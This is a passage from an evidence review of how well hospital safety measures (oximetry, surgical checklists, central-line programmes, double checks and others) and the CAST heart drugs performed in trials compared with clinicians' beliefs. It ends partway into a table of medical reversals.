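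The argument about numbers is easy to check. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a monitor halves a risk of 1 in 10,000, here the risk of dying because of the anaesthetic. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's *power*) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of patients they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

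where p₁ is the death rate without the monitor and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00005, the part in square brackets is about 0.00015 and the divisor is 0.0000000025, so n is about 470,000, the figure given earlier. A trial that large would expect 47 deaths in one group and about 24 in the other. At the same death rates, the Danish trial would have expected one death without the monitor and half a death with it.

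According to Cooper, Moller similarly estimated from the rates in his own trial that showing a 25% reduction in heart attacks with 90% power would take 500,000 patients, and that showing the same reduction in deaths to which the anaesthetic contributed would take a million or more. The defenders are therefore right that the trial could not have shown whether oximeters prevent deaths from anaesthesia. It could not even have reliably detected a 10% fall in hospital deaths from all causes.

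The trial was better able to detect a change in complications after surgery, because about one patient in ten had one. Pedersen and colleagues calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 9.5% to 8%. By the usual approximation, its results are compatible with anything from 0.2 percentage points fewer complications in the monitored group to 1.4 points more. The true range is probably somewhat wider, because the trial randomised whole operating theatres rather than individual patients. Still, any reduction in complications from oximetry in these hospitals was very small.

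The anaesthetists' memories of rescues could still be accurate. Eighteen per cent of 104 is about 19 people. If each of them had used the oximeter to spare one patient a complication, the monitored group would have had 19 fewer complications among 10,312 patients, a reduction of just under 0.2 percentage points, which is too small for the trial to detect. But all 19 could also have been mistaken, and the trial's results would have been much the same.

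Moller suggested that future trials concentrate on patients at higher risk, in whom a benefit should be easier to find. A later American trial did this with 1,219 patients recovering from heart or chest surgery. Nurses could see continuous oximeter readings for one group and checked the other periodically. Fourteen patients died in each group. With continuous monitoring, 6.7% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 8.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The difference was much clearer for transfers due to lung problems, with 8 patients in the continuously monitored group and 27 in the other. This is the best evidence from a trial that oximetry helps some patients, but the ward staff who decided on transfers knew who had a monitor and followed no standard criteria.

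### The safety record after monitoring standards

Supporters of oximetry rely mainly on anaesthesia's safety record before and after hospitals adopted monitoring standards. Harvard's teaching hospitals introduced theirs in 1985. In *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a chapter of a 2001 evidence review for the US government, Islam and Auerbach report that these hospitals had 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia in about a million cases between 1976 and 1988, only one of them after the standards were introduced. Eichhorn cites a later analysis of more patients in which such accidents fell more than fivefold, to almost none.

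The early Harvard figures are suggestive but not conclusive. About 319,000 of the million cases came after the change. If the standards had made no difference, about three or four of the 11 accidents would be expected in that period, and there would be one or none about 9% of the time by chance. Duncan and Cohen add that the standards included several measures besides oximetry, such as requiring an anaesthetist to stay in the room, so even a real improvement could not be attributed to one device. They also calculate that, if monitoring caused the whole improvement, hospitals had to monitor nearly 78,000 patients to prevent one accident.

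Eichhorn relies most on malpractice insurance premiums, which fell by 66% for Harvard's anaesthetists between 1986 and 1991. He argues that insurers would not have cut them unless accidents had become much rarer and less severe. That is reasonable, but an oximeter can also lower premiums without preventing an injury. Duncan and Cohen describe a review of 100 claims in which the oximeter's readings helped doctors argue that low oxygen had not caused the harm, and they suggest that the technology may be more useful legally than medically.

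Death rates over a longer period fit the monitoring explanation less well. Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries*, combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. Deaths due solely to anaesthesia fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 per million in the 1970s and 1980s, and to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. About 94% of the decline had therefore happened by the 1970s and 1980s, and oximeters were in wide use for only the last few years of that period. Patients also became sicker on average, so the raw death rates probably understate how much anaesthesia improved.

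OpenAnesthesia's current teaching article *pulse oximetry* gives monitoring more credit. It contrasts a death rate of about 1 in 10,000 in the early 1980s with 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 after standard monitoring became widespread. The figures from Bainbridge and colleagues imply a much smaller change over roughly the same period, from about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 29,000. Duncan and Cohen had warned in 1991 against comparing such rates, because studies differ in how long after surgery they count deaths and how they decide whether the anaesthetic was to blame. They also listed other possible explanations for the improvement, including new drugs and longer training. Death rates in Britain and Canada had improved independently of the new monitors.

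Oximeters may still prevent some rare disasters. An anaesthetist who has put a breathing tube into the patient's gullet, for example, has only minutes to discover the mistake. Monitoring is also cheap and carries little risk, so a hospital could sensibly use it without proof from a trial. Islam and Auerbach say that the American society adopted its standards on "only speculative evidence" and that few clinicians doubt them. The Danish result showed that anaesthetists could be almost unanimous about a device whose effect on patients was too small for a trial of 20,000 people to find, though it did not refute their belief that oximeters prevent disasters.

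### The pulmonary artery catheter

Doctors were at least as confident in the pulmonary artery catheter, a thin tube threaded through a vein and the right side of the heart into the artery leading to the lungs. It measures pressures and blood flow that doctors would otherwise have to estimate, and from the 1970s they used it widely to guide treatment in intensive care. When Canadian researchers tried to run a randomised trial in the 1980s, they enrolled only 33 of 148 potentially eligible patients. For many of the others, the doctor in charge thought it unethical to treat them without the catheter.

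Doubts grew after *The effectiveness of right heart catheterization in the initial care of critically ill patients* (Connors, Speroff and colleagues, 1996) compared 5,735 patients who had or had not received a catheter. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those with a catheter had 24% higher odds of dying within 30 days. The comparison was observational, so doctors may have chosen the catheter for patients who were sicker in ways the records did not capture.

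Randomised trials then found neither the benefit doctors had expected nor the extra deaths. Sandham, Hull and colleagues (2003) assigned 1,994 older, high-risk surgical patients to treatment guided by a catheter or to standard care. In hospital, 7.8% of the catheter group and 7.7% of the standard-care group died. Eight patients in the catheter group had a blood clot in the lungs, compared with none in the standard-care group. In the British PAC-Man trial of 1,041 intensive-care patients (Harvey, Harrison and colleagues, 2005), 68% of those with a catheter and 66% of those without one died in hospital.

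These patients died often enough for trials to measure the effect, so the defence that applies to oximetry is much weaker here. Shah, Hasselblad and colleagues (2005) pooled 13 trials with 5,051 patients and found that the odds of death were 4% higher with the catheter, with a margin of error from 10% lower to 20% higher. This makes a large reduction in deaths very unlikely. The catheter gives accurate measurements, but doctors may have lacked treatments that would let them use the extra information to improve survival. Islam and Auerbach had already described the catheter in 2001 as having "substantial face validity but unclear impact on patient outcomes".

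Use of the catheter in US hospitals fell by about two-thirds between 1993 and 2004, and much of that fall came before the results of the largest trials were reported.

### Bed alarms and smart infusion pumps

A bed alarm uses a pressure sensor to alert nurses when a patient starts to get up. American hospitals had a financial reason to try them after October 2008, when Medicare, the public insurer for older people, stopped paying the extra cost of treating injuries from falls in hospital. Nobody appears to have asked nurses beforehand how many falls they expected alarms to prevent, so the only evidence that people expected them to work is that hospitals bought them.

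In *Effects of an Intervention to Increase Bed Alarm Use to Prevent Falls in Hospitalized Patients*, Shorr, Chandler and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 16 nursing units in one hospital into two groups and gave one group training and technical support in using bed alarms. The units treated 27,672 patients during the study. Nurses in the supported units used alarms on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with about 2 in the other units. The trial found no reduction in falls. The estimated fall rate was 9% higher in the supported units, with a margin of error from 15% lower to 53% higher.

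The trial tested a programme that encouraged nurses to use bed alarms, which is the kind of measure a hospital manager can introduce. Even with this encouragement, nurses used an alarm on only about 6% of patient-days, so the trial provides little evidence on whether an alarm protects a patient who has one. An alarm may not prevent a fall, because a nurse has only a few seconds to reach the room after it sounds.

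Smart infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein and display a warning if a nurse enters a dose outside preset safe limits. Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues (2005) tested these warnings in *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients*. They switched the warnings on in some periods and off in others, while the pumps recorded every infusion for 744 heart surgery patients. Serious medication errors occurred at a rate of 2.41 per 100 patient-pump-days with the warnings and 2.03 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of these errors hurt nobody, so the error rate was partly a proxy for harm.

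One reason for the disappointing result was that nurses bypassed the drug library for about a quarter of infusions, so the pumps could not check those doses. The researchers could observe this execution gap directly in the pumps' records. Most US hospitals had smart pumps by the early 2010s despite the result, and these purchases are again the main evidence of what hospitals believed.

### Filters against stroke and an envelope against infection

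Some devices need no response from staff once they are in place. Doctors can replace a diseased aortic valve by passing a new one through an artery, which can dislodge debris and cause a stroke. The Sentinel device consists of two small filters that doctors place in arteries leading to the brain and remove after the procedure. In an earlier trial of 363 patients, researchers found debris in the filters of 99% of the patients they examined. Seeing that debris could easily convince a doctor that the device works, but belief was far from universal, as US doctors were using filters in only about 13% of these procedures by the end of 2019.

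Two large trials have since measured stroke rates. In PROTECTED TAVR (Kapadia, Makkar and colleagues, 2022), 3,000 patients had their valves replaced, some with the filters and some without. Within three days, or before discharge if that came sooner, 2.3% of the filter group and 2.9% of the others had a stroke, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result for disabling strokes, a secondary outcome, looked more promising, at 0.5% with the filters and 1.3% without.

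That secondary result gave doctors a reason to keep using the filters, and the larger BHF PROTECT-TAVI trial (Kharbanda, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) tested it. Among 7,635 British patients, 2.1% of those assigned to filters had a stroke, compared with 2.2% of those assigned to no filter. For disabling strokes the figures were 1.2% and 1.4%, so the advantage from the first trial had almost disappeared. The filters catch debris, but much of it may be harmless, and some strokes come from debris that bypasses the filters or travels after the doctor has removed them.

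An antibacterial envelope for implanted heart devices reduced the infections it was designed to prevent. The envelope is a mesh pouch that holds a pacemaker or defibrillator under the skin and releases two antibiotics for about a week. An infection there is dangerous and usually requires removing the whole device. Doctors in the United States had been using an envelope of this kind since about 2008. No one seems to have surveyed their expectations, but observational comparisons had reported large reductions in infection, often of well over half.

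In the WRAP-IT trial (Tarakji, Mittal and colleagues, 2019), which the manufacturer funded, 6,983 patients received a heart device with or without the envelope, and all of them had the usual precautions against infection. Over the next 12 months, 25 patients with the envelope and 42 without it had a major infection, a reduction of about 40% (from 1.2% of patients to 0.7%). At that rate, doctors would need to use roughly 200 envelopes to prevent one major infection. The margin of error runs from a 2% reduction to a 64% one. Those who expected the envelope to reduce infections were right, but anyone who relied on the earlier comparisons probably expected too large a reduction.

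The envelope may have succeeded where the stroke filters failed because its antibiotics act directly on the bacteria that cause the infection, whereas only some of the debris that a filter catches would ever have caused a stroke. Both devices work without anyone having to notice an alarm and respond, so that feature does not explain the difference in results.

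## Checklists, double checks and safety programmes in hospitals

Some hospital safeguards consist entirely of what staff do, such as reading out a checklist, asking a colleague to verify a dose or following a set routine when inserting a catheter. These are harder to randomise than devices such as stroke filters and antibacterial envelopes. A surgical team that has learned a checklist can't unlearn it for patients in a control group, and a health ministry may have made the checklist compulsory before anyone proposes a trial. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing hospitals or time periods.

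### What these comparisons can show

The simplest design is the *before-and-after study*, which measures harm in the same hospitals before and after they adopt a safeguard. Suppose infections average 12 per 1,000 patients in the three years before a new hygiene rule and 6 in the three years after it. The rate has halved, but the study can't establish whether the rule caused the drop.

A *controlled before-and-after study* also measures hospitals that did not adopt the rule. If their rate fell from 12 to 7 over the same years, the rule's estimated effect is only the difference between the two declines, which is 1 infection per 1,000 patients. This estimate is fair if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Hospitals that volunteer for a safety programme may already be improving faster than others, which would make the estimate too high. Comparison hospitals may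 also copy the programme, which would make it too low.

An *interrupted time series* uses many measurements on each side of the change and compares the later ones with the trend that already existed. Analysts usually fit a line with a possible break in it:

rate = a + b × t + c × A + d × A × (t − t₀)

Here t is time, t₀ is when the rule began, and A is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The starting level is a, the existing trend is b, any sudden jump when the rule begins is c, and any later change in the trend is d. If the yearly rates in the example were 14, 12 and 10 before the rule and 8, 6 and 4 after it, then b is −2 and both c and d are zero. Infections kept falling by 2 a year, so there is no sign that the rule did anything. This design handles steady trends well, but it can't separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that happened at the same time.

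### The surgical safety checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item checklist for operating theatres. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are technical, such as confirming that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour or that a pulse oximeter is working. Others are meant to get people talking, such as having team members introduce themselves by name and role.

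Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist with a before-and-after study in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Each hospital recorded outcomes for several hundred patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then recorded outcomes for several hundred more. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

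The results impressed people who had to decide quickly whether to adopt the checklist. In the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009), the study's senior author, the surgeon Atul Gawande, said there should be "no time wasted in introducing these checklists". Four countries had already set up national programmes, and England's health service began its own within weeks.

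Staff who had used the checklist were also confident in it. The research team surveyed 257 clinicians at seven of the hospitals before reporting any results. About 80% agreed that the checklist had made surgery safer, 79% thought it had helped prevent errors, and 93% would want it used if they had an operation themselves. Deaths at an average hospital in the study fell from about seven to four, too small a change for staff to learn much from, but complications fell from about 52 to 34, which some staff may have noticed. Support was weaker elsewhere. In pooled surveys from many hospitals, 22% of professionals considered the checklist a waste of time and 44% reported resistance to it or disbelief in its benefits.

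The complication rate fell at all eight hospitals, although the fall was statistically significant at only three. One hospital had a very large drop, from 21.4% to 5.5%, but without it the overall rate would still have fallen from about 10% to 7%. Better timing of antibiotics plausibly explains that hospital's improvement, since the share of its patients who got them at the right time rose from 30% to 96%.

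The improvement at another hospital is harder to explain. Complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though staff performed all six of the tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. The cause may have been better teamwork, which the researchers could not measure there, or something unrelated to the checklist. Haynes and colleagues acknowledged that people may work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the *Hawthorne effect*). Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff without an observer still knew that their hospital was taking part.

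A much larger test followed in Ontario, which made its hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist from July 2010 onwards. All of them adopted one within about two years. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations before adoption with 106,370 afterwards in 101 hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both changes.

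The margin of error for deaths runs from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. The Ontario results could therefore reflect a useful benefit, but they rule out anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study.

### Poor execution or an inflated first estimate

*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) has the subtitle "Overpromised or Underdelivered?", which summarises the two possible explanations. Either the checklist was never as effective as it first seemed, or it was effective but Ontario's hospitals implemented it badly.

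Hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations once the publication rule took effect. Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on medical error, doubted these figures in an editorial, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* took its title from his objection. Almost all the hospitals had some educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. Alex Haynes and Gawande debated David Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Haynes and Gawande added that changing how teams work takes longer than the few months the Ontario researchers allowed, and that the Ontario figures included many minor operations in which hardly anyone dies.

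The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because the Ontario researchers reported deaths among inpatients separately. The inpatient death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a proportional reduction of about 8%, close to the figure for all patients. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than those that adopted it late.

Staff in the original study also used the checklist incompletely, performing all six tracked steps for only 57% of patients after the hospitals introduced it. If such incomplete use could nearly halve deaths, incomplete use doesn't easily explain why the checklist had so little effect in Ontario. A defender of the checklist could argue that the six steps are a poor measure of execution and that the conversation between team members matters more, but nobody measured that conversation in either study.

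Urbach and Dimick argue that the first estimate was inflated. They find it implausible that confirming names and routine steps could prevent half of deaths after surgery, especially when modern hospitals already required most of those steps. They also argue that favourable results often come from selected patients or hospitals. In a Dutch hospital, patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had less than half the odds of dying, but the overall change in deaths was not significant before the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Teams are less likely to finish a checklist when they are rushing a bleeding patient into theatre, and such patients are more likely to die whether or not the checklist is finished.

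The result was similar in South Carolina, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme and did not fall in the others. The programme may have caused the fall, or the hospitals that completed it may already have been improving. Haynes and Gawande accept that capable teams are the most likely to use a checklist well, but reply that even these teams need a tool.

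Selective publication can also inflate estimates. Of 101 Ontario hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about two or three in each direction. If each hospital had studied only itself, the six studies showing significant improvement would have been the most likely to be published.

De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, reviewed 25 studies of the checklist, only four of which had a comparison group over the same period. Complications fell significantly in 10 of 20 studies and deaths in 4 of 18. None of the 13 studies that measured deaths in developed countries found a significant reduction, but three of the four in developing countries did. Hospitals with high complication rates have more room to improve, and some of the checklist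 items may have been new to them. Several studies combined the checklist with team training. In one American hospital, complications fell from about 24% to 16% after three training sessions, and then to 8% after staff started using the checklist.

A randomised trial in Norway gives the checklist more support. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every group eventually adopts the safeguard, in random order. Five surgical specialties in two hospitals introduced the checklist one after another, a few weeks apart. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations without the checklist to 11.5% of those in which staff used all of it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance.

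Haugen and colleagues' headline figure, a fall in complications of 8.4 percentage points, leaves out operations in which staff did not complete the checklist. Urbach and Dimick object to this, but it matters less than they imply, because complications still fell by 7.5 points with those operations included. A more serious problem is that the mix of patients changed, as the share of orthopaedic operations rose from 33% before the checklist to 55% after it. The researchers adjusted for this, but randomising only five specialties could not ensure that the groups were alike.

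A smaller Indian trial randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. With it, 5.7% of patients died, compared with 10% without it, but total complications were not clearly different. In a pooled analysis of three randomised trials, deaths were 41% lower and complications 36% lower with the checklist. Most of the patients in that analysis came from the Norwegian trial, and staff in all three trials knew when they were using the checklist.

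The most favourable evidence from a whole country comes from *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, in which Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues used an interrupted time series covering 2000 to 2014. The death rate after surgery was almost flat before hospitals began introducing the checklist, fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year while they introduced it between 2008 and 2010, and fell more slowly after that. Non-surgical patients had no similar improvement, which counts against a general trend in hospital care as the explanation. But Scottish hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme with many other components, so the time series cannot isolate its effect. Two of the researchers, Haynes and Gawande, had helped create the checklist.

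The checklist probably reduces complications in at least some hospitals, and Gawande was probably right that hospitals should use it. But the near-halving of deaths was a poor predictor of the effect of making it compulsory in a wealthy country. Even Urbach and Dimick strongly encourage its continued use, mainly for its effects on teamwork and on the nurses who take part.

### Central-line infections in Michigan and England

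A central line is a catheter that doctors thread into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood along it, and the resulting infections often kill patients who are already very ill. In 2004 Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues began a programme in Michigan to prevent these infections. Staff washed their hands, covered the patient with sterile drapes, cleaned the skin with chlorhexidine, avoided the vein in the groin where possible and removed lines that were no longer needed. They used a checklist to record whether doctors had followed the routine, and nurses had authority to stop a doctor who had not.

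Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported results from 103 intensive-care units. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months, as The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* recounts. (A catheter-day is one day with one line in one patient.) The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero after three months. This was an uncontrolled before-and-after study, but the reduction was very large, and each step in the routine directly targets a route by which bacteria reach the blood.

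England tried to repeat the result with a programme called Matching Michigan, which intensive-care units joined in groups between 2009 and 2011. The later groups reported their infections while they waited to join, so they served as a comparison. Bion and colleagues (2013) found that the infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to about 1.5, a drop similar to Michigan's. But infections had also been falling in the units that had not yet joined, and the decline did not speed up after units received the training. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections, which the government had been pressing hospitals to reduce for years.

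The English result is stronger evidence about the programme than about the hygiene routine itself. If most units were already using chlorhexidine and sterile drapes, a programme promoting them could change little, however well they work. The first estimate, from Michigan, may also be too high, because there was no comparison group and some of the decline may have happened anyway.

Other researchers later tested the Michigan approach with comparison groups. Marsteller and colleagues (2012) randomised 45 American intensive-care units to start the programme immediately or later. Infections fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in the units that started immediately and from 2.7 to 2.2 in those that waited. Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues (2011) compared deaths among older intensive-care patients in Michigan and neighbouring states. By the second year, the odds of death had fallen by 24%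 in Michigan and by 16% in the other states. A researcher using only Michigan's before-and-after figures would have credited the programme with the whole 24% reduction, about three times the 8-point difference between Michigan and the other states.

Supporters of the Michigan programme were therefore right that it prevented infections, at least in hospitals that had not already adopted its methods. The programme and the surgical checklist both produced striking early results, but the programme targeted one kind of infection whose causes doctors understood well, whereas the checklist was meant to reduce almost everything that can go wrong in an operation.

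### Staff who saw real improvement

The Safer Patients Initiative was a British programme that tried to improve safety across whole hospitals. The Health Foundation, a charity, paid for it in four hospitals from 2004 and later in 20 more. The hospitals worked on infection control, drug safety, care during surgery and the early detection of patients who were getting worse. The second phase aimed to cut adverse events by 30% and deaths by 15%.

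Staff in the programme told Benn and colleagues (2009) that it had improved care and teamwork. Benning and colleagues (2011) then compared nine of the second-phase hospitals with nine similar hospitals outside the programme. They examined patients' notes and measured infections, use of soap and hand rub, and staff attitudes before and after.

Care improved about as much in the comparison hospitals as in the programme hospitals. In both groups, nurses checked patients' breathing rates more often, use of soap and hand rub rose sharply, and infections with two dangerous bacteria, MRSA and *Clostridium difficile*, fell. Doctors' use of a recommended score for the severity of pneumonia rose from 2% of patients to 42% in the programme hospitals and from 2% to 21% in the others. Even that difference could have been due to chance, because the researchers reviewed only 50 to 60 such patients in each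 group at each stage.

One result did favour the programme. Among medical patients whose notes the researchers reviewed, deaths fell from 10.3% to 6.1% in the programme hospitals and rose from 17.3% to 21.4% in the others. The difference between these changes was barely statistically significant, and reviewers judged fewer than 8% of the deaths avoidable, so better care could hardly have caused such a large difference. The two groups had also started with very different death rates.

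The participants were probably right that their hospitals had become safer. They may have been wrong about the cause, but they could not have discovered that from inside their own hospitals. Richard Lilford, who led the evaluation, and his colleagues later described such cases as a "rising tide", in which the ideas behind a programme spread so widely that hospitals outside it improve too. Experts who see harm decline after a safeguard is introduced can easily make the same mistake of giving the safeguard too much credit.

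### Double-checking and mixed-case drug names

Many hospitals require a second nurse to verify the drug, dose and patient before the first nurse gives certain medicines. Schwappach and colleagues (2018) surveyed 274 cancer nurses in Switzerland, who said they believed very strongly in double-checking and were confident that they did it well.

The measured benefit of double-checking medicines is small or uncertain. In a trial on Australian wards for older patients, Kruse and colleagues (1992) found 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses when two nurses gave the medicines and 3.0 when one did. That is about one fewer error for every 1,200 doses, and most drug errors cause no harm. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors or harm compared with a single check.

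Westbrook and colleagues (2021) found one possible reason at an Australian children's hospital, where few double checks were independent. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing what the first nurse concluded. If the first nurse says, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?", the second is likely to agree. The researchers watched nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them, and nurses double-checked more than 90% of those, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. Errors were not detectably less common when nurses carried out a required check than when they skipped it or left it incomplete.

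Nurses also double-checked 416 doses for which the policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these than for other doses that did not require a check. Nurses who ask for help voluntarily may pay more attention to the answer, but they may also be more careful in general, so this comparison does not show whether voluntary checks work better.

Mixed-case lettering is meant to prevent a different error, confusing two drugs with similar names. Labels and computer screens use capitals for the parts that differ, as in predniSONE and prednisoLONE. In a survey by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity that promotes the lettering, 87% of respondents thought it helped reduce such errors, and 64% said it had stopped them from dispensing or giving the wrong drug. Laboratory experiments also gave some reason for confidence, since capitals could make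 similar names easier to tell apart.

Zhong and colleagues (2016) searched the records of nearly 1.7 million stays at 42 American children's hospitals between 2004 and 2012 for patterns suggesting that someone had confused the drugs in one of 12 pairs. They used an interrupted time series to compare the years before and after 2007, when American hospitals came under pressure to adopt the lettering. They found no significant change in the level or trend of these potential errors.

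This is good evidence against a large effect, but the records showed only suspicious sequences of drugs, some of which were no doubt intentional. Hospitals that adopted the lettering well after 2007 would also have made any change harder to detect. And if pharmacists already caught most mix-ups before patients received the drug, the lettering could have helped pharmacists without changing the researchers' counts. So the respondents who said that capital letters had saved them from an error may sometimes have been right.

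### What hospitals record and what staff do

The double-checking study is the clearest measurement of poor execution here, because the observers saw both that a check took place and how the nurses did it. Hospital records usually show only that a check took place. De Jager and colleagues note that administrative databases may give higher figures for checklist use than observers do. Haynes and Gawande report that an early order to use the surgical checklist in England led to very high rates of documentation but only patchy changes in practice. Research studies often omit execution too. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies and found that only 38% described how teams completed the checklist. Among those that did, the benefits to communication and safety culture were clearer than the benefits to patients.

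Poor execution alone does not establish an execution gap, because the safeguard might have done just as little if staff had carried it out perfectly. Comparing patients who got the full procedure with those who didn't is unreliable, as the Dutch checklist figures and the Norwegian trial illustrate. The Norwegian trial's published percentages imply a complication rate of 20% before hospitals introduced the checklist and about 15% afterwards when staff used only part of it or none of it. Partial use may have helped, but some of the improvement probably came from the change in patients or something else happening in the hospitals.

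A better test would randomise the support that hospitals receive for carrying out a safeguard, then measure staff behaviour and patient outcomes. The closest evidence for the surgical checklist is weaker, a before-and-after comparison at two academic hospitals. *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* reports that staff completed more items, and carried them out more faithfully, after the hospitals redesigned and reintroduced their checklists. An exploratory analysis suggested that serious complications also became less common. This fits the view that execution matters, but the comparison is open to the same doubts as the original checklist study.

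Better execution would not have made every safeguard effective. Mixed-case lettering only requires staff to read the label, yet it produced no detectable change in potential errors. In the Safer Patients Initiative, staff improved their practice, but practice also improved at hospitals that had never joined.

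## How often accepted medical practices fail when tested

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised the death rate

Oximeters and surgical checklists helped patients less than many of their users believed, but trials found no clear sign that either caused deaths. Two heart drugs of the 1980s, encainide and flecainide, did cause deaths, although the doctors who prescribed them had a plausible reason to expect them to save lives.

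Many heart attack survivors have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, even after accounting for how well their hearts pumped. Doctors also knew that an extra beat could set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that they would prevent sudden deaths.

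More than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989, according to a manufacturers' estimate reported in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989). US regulators had approved the drugs for life-threatening rhythms and, with a warning, for milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also used them widely to suppress benign extra beats. In a survey of US cardiologists from around that time, about half of the respondents gave some drug for irregular rhythms to patients like those in the trial. However, only a quarter of the cardiologists surveyed responded, and the respondents' usual first choice was a beta blocker, a different type of drug.

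The US government-sponsored Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only the roughly three-quarters whose extra beats a drug suppressed. Drug treatment had therefore already worked, by the proxy measure, in everyone who then received a drug.

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients taking them died this way, compared with 16 taking the placebo. The trial's safety board had been surprised to see this pattern in interim results in April 1989, and the researchers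 stopped giving both drugs. They continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped that part early too, after too many patients died in their first two weeks on it.

A doctor could hardly have noticed this from their own patients. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them. A sudden death would look like a result of the disease the drug was meant to treat, while heart recordings would show improvement in patient after patient. The proxy could also miss a treatment's benefit. Maloney notes that beta blockers helped heart attack survivors live longer, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats.

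Philosophers of medicine disagree about what went wrong. Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should trust trials over reasoning about mechanisms. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, Holman blames the drug companies' influence on what doctors believed and concludes that the case doesn't settle which kind of evidence is better. Maloney's editorial gives some support to both views. He describes a large marketing campaign that played down the drugs' known tendency to cause dangerous heart rhythms, but also says that no data supported treating patients merely because they had frequent extra beats.

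The trial does not show how many of the 200,000 users the drugs killed, because many users were unlike the trial's patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later made the opposite mistake by applying the trial's result to people with heart conditions that were not included in it.

### Counting reversals

The failure of the heart drugs was a *medical reversal*, which occurs when a better study shows that an accepted practice is no better than what it replaced or than doing without it. Vinay Prasad, an American cancer doctor, and his colleagues have tried to count reversals by reading leading journals year by year.

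Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, examined every original article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 981 tested a new medical practice and 363 tested an established one. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, added two more journals and later years but counted only randomised trials. When a trial went against an established practice, they looked for a systematic review of all the evidence and dropped the case if the review favoured the practice. This removed 19 of 415 candidates, leaving 396 reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to leading cancer journals.

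| Journals and years | Tests of established practices | Reversed | Confirmed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 (40%) | 217 (60%) |
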